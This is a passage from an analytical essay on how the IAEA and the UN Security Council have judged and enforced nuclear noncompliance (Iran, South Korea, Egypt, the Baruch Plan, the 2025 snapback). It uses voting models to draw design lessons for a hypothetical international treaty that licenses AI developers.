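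Her answer deals with complaints about the Board's votes, but Iran has also complained about what the staff write. In 2010 it asked them to state that all declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful use, the wording they used for other states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. In reports on Iran, they added that the Agency could not give credible assurance about undeclared material. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, refused, saying that there was no standard wording and that the different versions reflected how the Iranian issue had evolved.

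The staff's annual report for 2008 had included the reassuring sentence about Egypt, although Egypt had declared more previously unreported material and inspectors had not traced the source of some highly enriched uranium particles. Goldschmidt called the sentence misleading. The staff had good grounds for treating Iran more severely, since Iran's secret programme was far larger and the Security Council had imposed sanctions on it. But Amano would have given Iran a better answer if he had cited these reasons.

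Daniel Joyner, a law professor, makes a more basic objection in Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards* (2012). He counts three standards in the reports on Iran:

1. Iran has not diverted its declared nuclear material.
2. Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.
3. All nuclear material in Iran is in peaceful use.

Joyner argues that only the first is lawful. Iran's agreement provides for safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", and in his view those terms set up a system for checking declarations. He asks why states would have needed the 1997 Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, if the older agreements already let them look for undeclared work. Because the staff had confirmed that Iran's declared material was in peaceful use, he concluded that Iran was in full compliance.

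Ford (2012) replied in *"All" materials means all materials* that "all" includes material a state has not declared. Joyner (2012) answered that Ford had left out the clause about the terms of the agreement. Persbo (2012) sided with Ford and accused Joyner of cherry-picking. Heinonen, Albright and Kittrie (2012) also argued in *Understanding the IAEA's Mandate in Iran* that Joyner was wrong.

Carlson's reading of the agreements is the most convincing reply. The agreements let the Board act if the Agency cannot verify that a state has not diverted material "required to be safeguarded", which covers more than the material the state has declared. Otherwise a state could escape the ban on nuclear weapons by not declaring its material. The Board had also pursued undeclared plutonium in North Korea in 1993, four years before the Additional Protocol existed. This suggests that inspectors were already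 responsible for looking for undeclared material, and that the protocol gave them better tools to do it.

The staff applied the same standard to South Korea. In their annual statements for 2005 and 2006, South Korea was among the states they were still evaluating for undeclared material, and they did not clear it until the 2007 statement. So even if Joyner were right about the law, this standard would not show that the IAEA had singled Iran out.

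Two of Joyner's other points do matter for impartiality. In its reports, the staff claimed that the Board had confirmed its wider mandate, and cited a 1995 meeting. Joyner looked up the record and found that the chair had read out a summary, several members had objected, and nobody had voted. He also quotes ElBaradei, who acknowledged in 2006 that some of the access the Board wanted from Iran went beyond what Iran's agreements formally required. Barry Kellman, a law professor who replied to Joyner's post, argues that the Security Council made the Board's demands binding under resolution 1737. But the Council adopted that resolution in December 2006, ten months after the Board made those demands.

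Iran could not easily settle the argument because its safeguards agreement lets either side take disputes about interpretation to arbitration, but not disputes about a finding by the Board. An AI treaty could let a licensee ask a tribunal what a term of its licence means before anyone has accused the licensee of a breach. The tribunal's answer would apply to all ten licensees.

### Who comes under suspicion

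Even a fair judge can decide only the cases that reach it. In February 1993 the Board viewed American satellite images of a suspected nuclear waste site in North Korea, the first time it had been shown a member's intelligence. North Korea's ambassador called the images fake. Intelligence also helped build the cases against Iraq, Iran and Syria, and all four cases ended in findings of noncompliance. Neither South Korea's case nor Egypt's began with a tip from a foreign government. This difference does not prove bias, since spies naturally pay more attention to large secret programmes than to old laboratory experiments.

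Still, governments choose what to share and when. American and British specialists had visited more than ten sites in Libya before the IAEA knew anything about the talks. Israel warned the United States in 2006 that Syria seemed to be building a reactor, and the Americans agreed by 2007. Israel bombed the site that September, but the United States did not inform the IAEA until the following April. When inspectors arrived in June, Syria had razed the remains and put up a new building. The delay deprived the inspectors of most of the physical evidence, and ElBaradei complained that it had made the Agency look foolish.

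Uneven detection can have a large effect on findings. Suppose ten AI licensees break their terms equally often. Foreign intelligence services watch five of them closely, so inspectors learn of 80% of those licensees' breaches but only 20% of the others'. Even if the judges never make a mistake, the first five will receive four out of every five findings. Their sponsoring states will complain of bias and cite these figures, although the judges have treated every case alike.

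Inspectors can at least test the information they receive. IAEA staff, for example, recognised that documents about uranium sales from Niger to Iraq were forged. An AI secretariat could also record how each case began and publish the totals. If most investigations had started with tips from one government, the secretariat could spend more of its own inspection time on the other licensees.

### Whether the staff are more even-handed

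The IAEA's staff called South Korea's failures a matter of "serious concern", which was stronger language than they had used in their first report on Iran. In their public statement for 2004, they also said that three states, which they did not name, had failed to report past nuclear work. The three were South Korea, Iran and Libya.

IAEA officials were less consistent about when to press a case. Blix asked North Korea for a special inspection, which lets inspectors go beyond their routine visits. ElBaradei refused to ask Syria for one, saying there was no obvious legal basis, although Findlay thinks the evidence was sufficient. In 2010, when Syria refused a routine inspection of a small reactor, the IAEA's legal adviser told Board members that a flat refusal would be inconsistent with Syria's obligations, but quickly added that the two sides were discussing a new date. Heinonen, by then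 head of safeguards, said privately that he would have called the refusal noncompliance.

Pressure from governments probably contributed. A British adviser told Amano that he could not "slay too many dragons at once", meaning that he already had Iran to deal with. Heinonen would not believe that members would back a special inspection until he saw strong support for the routine one, although the staff do not formally need their approval. A state may get gentler treatment because inspectors are busy with another country, or because it has more allies.

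The head of the staff can also have a personal interest in a case. ElBaradei is Egyptian, and he was standing for re-election when he reported on Egypt. Heinonen recalls that ElBaradei was keen to pursue the case, and ElBaradei says he told colleagues to apply the same standards as anywhere else. When Egypt's ambassador later sent a letter accusing the Agency of incompetence over the uranium particles, ElBaradei told him to withdraw it or he would give the Board a detailed account of Egypt's own incompetence. A conciliatory letter arrived within days. A report to the Board should depend on what inspectors have found, not on whether an ambassador apologises. An AI treaty could require the head of the secretariat to hand over any case involving his own country to a deputy from another country.

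In 2005 ElBaradei opposed a finding against Iran. For the first half of that year the Board received only oral reports on the country, apparently to give a European agreement with Iran time to work. Peter Jenkins, then Britain's governor on the Board, says that ElBaradei was open about his views before the September vote and may have reduced support for the resolution. Findlay doubts that ElBaradei changed many votes, because Iran was also lobbying the same governments.

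On the whole, the staff seem to have described breaches more fairly than the Board did, but they were not clearly fairer in choosing which cases to pursue. An independent secretariat would need fixed rules for opening and reporting cases, because outsiders can compare those decisions less easily than published findings.

### Mild findings and written reasons

The Board could have treated South Korea and Egypt as it treated Romania and Libya. It found Romania and Libya in noncompliance but reported them to the Security Council for information only, and it commended Libya for giving up its programme. Some governments hoped that this would encourage Iran to cooperate too. If the Board had done the same for South Korea and Egypt in 2004 and 2005, all eight states would have received a finding, and the consequences would have reflected the differences between them.

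An AI treaty could help ensure that like cases are treated alike by considering the gravity of a breach only when choosing the remedy. The sponsoring state would have less reason to contest a finding of noncompliance if it could lead to no more than a warning. The state might still object to the label, as South Korea objected to a referral because it did not want to be grouped with North Korea and Iran. The staff would also need some freedom to settle trivial errors without the board, as the IAEA's staff do, but they should keep a list of what they settle.

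Outsiders can compare cases only if they can read about them. The IAEA has published all of its reports on Iran, more than 50 by 2015, after the United States suggested lifting the usual restrictions. By Findlay's count, it had published only about 40% of its reports on North Korea, and there was no written report on Romania. Findlay wants the Agency to publish its full annual report on how states have carried out safeguards, which would reveal more of the cases it handled gently. If an AI secretariat published only its accusations, outsiders could not tell whether it had excused another licensee for the same thing.

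Requiring written reasons for not finding noncompliance would have made the most difference to the IAEA's record. The Board dealt with South Korea's case in a short statement by its chair, and with Egypt's by endorsing the Director General's report. If the Board had been required to compare each case with the closest earlier one, it would have had to explain why Romania's 100 milligrams mattered more than South Korea's experiments. It would also have been harder to use South Korea's case as a precedent for Egypt's without saying what the two had in common.

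If a board must publish its reasons, future licensees can learn which excuses work. But published reasons also make it harder for the board to favor its friends, because the next licensee with the same evidence against it can demand the same result, even if its sponsoring state has no allies on the board.

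## Whether states accept a finding they opposed

Even a fair finding with published reasons achieves little if the sponsoring state ignores it. Supporters of high voting thresholds say that wide support makes a finding harder to ignore. But governments may agree only on the cases they were already willing to enforce. If so, a high threshold blocks disputed findings without making the others harder to ignore.

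### The veto dispute of 1946

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and license the rest. In his speech, which Atomic Archive publishes as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible" for offences including running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

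He argued that no country would give up a winning weapon in exchange for words alone, so it needed to know that cheats would be punished. He also argued that there would be little time for debate, because a government that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. An AI training run that takes seven weeks would leave far less time.

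Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, told the Commission that same June that attempts to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members were incompatible with the interests of the United Nations. He rejected the plan outright on 24 July. Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) points out that the authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States had the majority. The Soviet Union could block punishment in the Security Council but could not expect to win a vote in the new authority.

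The veto was not the only obstacle, so dropping the veto clause might not have saved the plan. Gromyko had proposed an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks of them, according to a telegram of 22 June from Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow. The Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up any bombs. When the Commission voted on Baruch's proposal on 31 December, the Soviet Union abstained on the grounds that the proposal did not prohibit the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* also cites the Soviet Union's unwillingness to surrender the veto. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

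Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that some delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic". Their objection had merit, because a treaty can remove a great power's legal right to block punishment but not its ability to resist it. A later draft, printed in a New Zealand parliamentary paper of 1949, denied governments any "legal right" to veto agreed punishments or obstruct inspections, but punishing the Soviet Union would still have meant confronting its army.

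Another part of Baruch's plan did not depend on a vote. Only the authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, so anyone else's plant would be "an unambiguous danger signal", and any state that saw it could respond. A large unlicensed data centre could be a similar signal in an AI regime. There is no such signal in the hypothetical case, because the accused licensee's data centre is legal and only the use of its chips is in dispute.

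### When losing states will obey

Baruch assumed that states could enforce a majority's decision against a great power. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli 2003; final version published 2006) drops that assumption.

In the model, governments repeatedly vote on whether to take a joint action that works only if every member takes part. If it works, each member gets a benefit B. Taking part costs some members θL, which is less than B, and others θH, which is more. The members choose a voting rule before they know whether their cost on each future issue will be low or high.

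If someone could force members who lost the vote to take part, the best rule would usually be some kind of majority. The action should go ahead when the share of members in favour is at least (θH − B)/(θH − θL). If B is 1, θL is 0.5 and θH is 2, that share is two thirds, or ten votes on a board of fifteen.

Without an enforcer, a government that loses a vote gains θH − B by refusing to take part, but the others respond by ending cooperation. It will obey only if

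θH − B ≤ δU/(1 − δ),

where U is a member's average benefit per decision and δ is the weight a government puts on the next decision compared with this one. Unanimity always works, because no government has to act against its own interests.

Suppose that each of the fifteen states favours the action 80% of the time, independently of the others. Under the two-thirds rule, U is about 0.21, so outvoted states will obey only if δ is at least 83%. Under unanimity, states would obey at any δ, but the board would act in only 3.5% of cases, and its members would get about a twelfth of the benefit they get under the two-thirds rule.

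Maggi and Morelli show that a threshold of twelve votes would not help. A losing state would gain just as much by refusing, while future cooperation would be worth slightly less to it because the board would act less often. In this example, the required δ would rise from 83% to 84%. Only unanimity removes the temptation to refuse. This counts against the claim that a supermajority makes a finding easier to enforce, at least where a single refusal can defeat the action.

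Frequent decisions help more than a higher threshold. A government that discounts the future by 5% a year would weight the next decision at 95% if the board decided something every year, but at only 77% if it did so every five years. It would obey in the first case and refuse in the second. A body that only judged ten licensees might vote too rarely for outvoted states to keep obeying it. If it also made regular decisions on licences and chip supplies, states would have more to lose by defying it.

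Maggi and Morelli also find that majority rule is easier to sustain when members have similar preferences or can compensate those who are outvoted. The United States and China are unlikely to agree often on each other's developers, so similar preferences would do little to sustain majority rule in an AI regime.

### A sponsoring state that can afford to refuse

The members in this model are alike. In practice, the state sponsoring a licensee may have more at stake in the case than any other member, and a great power may do fairly well outside the regime. Maggi and Morelli suggest, without proving it, that such states are harder to hold to a majority decision and that the best workable rule may give powerful members a veto. When the same example is extended, the condition quickly becomes harder to meet.

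| State that lost the vote | Gain from refusing | Future benefit at risk per decision | Lowest δ at which it obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member | 1 | 0.21 | 83% |
| Member that would keep half the benefits outside the regime | 1 | 0.10 | 91% |
| Member with four times as much to gain by refusing | 4 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Member with both advantages | 4 | 0.10 | 97% |

If the board voted every year, the government that discounts the future by 5% a year would obey a finding it opposed if it were an ordinary member, but would refuse if it were a great power defending its leading developer.

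Maggi and Morelli find that, for some values of δ, the best workable arrangement is majority rule for minor issues and unanimity for major ones. An AI regime built this way would rule on late reports and poor records by majority vote, but could revoke a licence only with the sponsoring state's consent. States would probably carry out any revocation that passed, but a developer with a loyal sponsor would almost never lose its licence, however dangerous its breach.

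The model leaves out at least two features of a real finding. States in the model disagree because their interests differ, but a real sponsoring state may sincerely believe that the inspectors misread the power records. Better evidence could persuade that government without a change to the voting rule. States founding an AI regime would also know which of them sponsored licensees, so they would choose a rule with their own developers in mind.

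The assumption that everyone must take part matters more. Closing a data centre requires the sponsoring state's cooperation, but the states that make chips can cut off its supply of new ones on their own. In another version of the model, the action can work without every member, and those who voted for it go ahead if there are enough of them. That version mostly assumes that states which stay out get none of the benefit. But stopping a dangerous training run would protect everyone, so some governments might vote for an embargo and leave others to bear the cost.

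### Two reports on Iran

In 2006, the Security Council acted on the IAEA's first report on Iran by telling Iran to halt certain nuclear work and cooperate with inspectors, and it imposed sanctions when Iran did not, according to the Arms Control Association. The Council adopted the first sanctions, in Resolution 1737, unanimously (UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *A negotiated settlement is the only long-term solution*), so Russia and China voted for them.

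In September 2026 both countries opposed the IAEA Board's report and said in a joint statement with Iran that it "lacks a legal basis". The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* judged Council action unlikely because either country could veto it. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the report "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

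The two cases differ in more than Russian and Chinese support. By 2026 UN sanctions on Iran had already returned, at least in the West's view, so the Council had less to add. Iran also claimed that American and Israeli bombing had made safe access to its nuclear sites "materially impossible".

Still, wide support in the 2006 case let the Council impose sanctions. Iran did not obey, but in the 2015 nuclear deal it accepted limits on its programme in return for relief from those sanctions. The support of Russia and China brought in governments that could put pressure on Iran, but that pressure took years to produce an agreement.

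Wide support for a finding does not persuade the accused state either. In March 2026, Britain and 135 other countries co-sponsored Resolution 2817 after Iranian attacks on Gulf states, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *The UK remains committed to finding a lasting and sustainable solution*. Iran rejected the resolution as politically motivated, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran calls on US to end aggression, lift maritime blockade*.

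The IAEA's Board needed only a simple majority in both 2006 and 2026. No voting rule created the agreement of 2006, and none could have recreated it in 2026. If the Board had needed the consent of Russia and China, the 2006 report would have passed and the 2026 report would have failed. Every report that passed would then have had great-power support, which would have made the rule look more effective than it was.

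### The snapback

In 2015, Iran made a nuclear deal with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union, and the Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231. UN sanctions would stop under the deal, so the negotiators had to plan for the risk that Russia or China might veto their return if Iran later broke it.

The resolution therefore required the Council to vote to continue sanctions relief, not to end it. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief. A permanent member could veto that resolution, so the veto now helped the accuser instead of the accused.

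Britain, France and Germany gave notice in August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted against a draft that would have extended the sanctions relief. No other attempt to preserve it succeeded, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire.

Russia and China had both agreed to the 2015 deal but refused to recognise this result. Russia argues that the United States abandoned the deal in 2018 and that the three European countries violated it, so none of them had the right to use the snapback. France says it never violated the deal. China's ambassador argues that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's consideration of the issue, according to Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*. On this view, states have no restored sanctions to obey.

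Many legal systems limit the remedies of a party that broke a contract first, so Russia's argument deserves an answer. But the procedure did not send the question to a court, and each side decided for itself whether the notice was valid. An AI treaty with a reversed vote could let a tribunal rule on the notice before the countdown ended. A great power might defy the tribunal too, but other governments would find it harder to claim the law was unclear.

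### Sanctions without monitors

The snapback revived a Security Council committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to report on violations. But both still depended on ordinary decisions, which Russia and China could block, much as the United States had blocked appointments at the WTO.

| Decision in 2026 | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a Council meeting on the sanctions, March | Passed by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions | Vetoes do not apply to procedural votes |
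| Appoint eight experts proposed in April | No appointments | Russia and China rejected the candidates |
| Choose a chair for the committee | No chair by September | Council members could not agree |
| Extend the panel's mandate, 17 September | Failed despite 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions | Russia and China vetoed it |

The quarrel over enforcing sanctions on Iran also delayed the choice of chairs for the Council's other committees. Massoud (2026) called the deadlock a record in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*. Pakistan suggested separating the Iran committee from the rest so that the others could get their chairs.

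The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Shortly afterwards, the British ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, told the General Assembly that the panel "will no longer operate" but that the sanctions "remain fully in force" and bind every member state (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*).

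Governments that reject the sanctions may also have something to hide from the monitors. An American diplomat said the panel would have exposed forbidden defence cooperation between Iran and its partners, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026). Britain accused Russia of receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine.

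Monitoring may continue outside the Council. After Russia's veto ended the UN panel on North Korea in 2024, a group of countries set up its own monitoring team. France, Germany, Britain and the United States could do the same for Iran, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the United States was seeking a new multilateral body by 1 October. Such a body could publish evidence, but Russia and China would probably give it no more help than they gave the North Korea panel.

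The reversed vote prevented Russia or China from blocking the return of the sanctions. Governments that wanted to freeze Iranian assets or stop arms sales could then cite a Security Council resolution, but those that wanted to keep trading could say that the resolution had expired. In March Britain was already telling unnamed states to stop evading the sanctions.

How much a divided response hurts an AI developer depends on what the dissenting states can supply. Suppose a developer buys 70% of its chips from states that accept a finding and 30% from states that reject it. If the dissenters can raise their sales by half, an embargo by the other states leaves the developer with 45% of its usual supply. If the dissenters already supply 70%, the same increase replaces everything the developer has lost.

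In the hypothetical case, eleven states might accept a finding while the sponsoring state and its three allies reject it. If the eleven include the states that make the chips, the developer will struggle to build its next data centre, but it can still finish a training run on the chips it already has.

### Leaving the regime

A state that cannot block a finding may leave the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal with three months' notice. North Korea first gave notice on 12 March 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection of suspected waste sites but before its Board had found North Korea in noncompliance. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect.

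On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty immediately, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period. The treaty's other members have never formally agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council still imposed sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, but by then the country had a nuclear weapon.

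No other state has announced its withdrawal from the treaty, which supports the reply that states will not leave a regime that benefits them. For an AI developer, the benefits could include access to foreign customers and advanced chips. Its sponsoring state would have to weigh losing that access against accepting the suspension of one training run.

Iran shows the limits of this reply. It has stayed in the treaty through two findings of noncompliance, but since June 2025 it has kept inspectors out of every nuclear facility except the Bushehr power plant for most of the time, and out of all of them for part of it. A state that can keep the benefits of membership while refusing inspections has no need to leave. An AI regime would therefore have to make chip sales and market access depend on continued inspections, so that a sponsoring state that shut inspectors out would lose both even if it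 never resigned.

How much a government loses by leaving also depends on how far ahead it looks. If membership is worth V a year and the government discounts the future by 10% a year, it loses 10V by leaving permanently. But if it believes that the next two years will decide which country leads in AI, it may count only the benefits from those years, which are worth about 1.7V. Its perceived loss is then about five sixths smaller, even though the regime offers the same benefits.

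The remaining members must also be willing to keep the departing state out. Maggi and Morelli think expulsion is a fairly credible punishment because the others can carry on without the expelled member and lose little. But members of an AI regime would lose a great deal if the departing state designed most of the chips or hosted half the licensees. The regime could then no longer inspect some of the most dangerous training runs. The others would want that state back, which would weaken their threat to exclude it.

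Exit rules can make a sudden departure less useful. A seven-week training run could finish within a three-month notice period, so the notice period helps only if suspensions and inspections continue throughout it. The treaty could also require that chips bought under the regime stay under inspection after a state leaves, much as Goldschmidt proposed for nuclear facilities. Inspection alone would be hard to enforce, because the departing state could keep inspectors out. Chips that stop working unless their licences are regularly renewed would be easier to control, provided the state could not bypass the lock.

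The developer may want to stay in the regime even if its government wants to leave. It would lose its foreign customers if the country left, and its investors might prefer a month's suspension to permanent exclusion from those markets. Where companies have political influence, their lobbying could keep the government in the regime, but lobbying would have less effect on a government that wanted the model for its armed forces.
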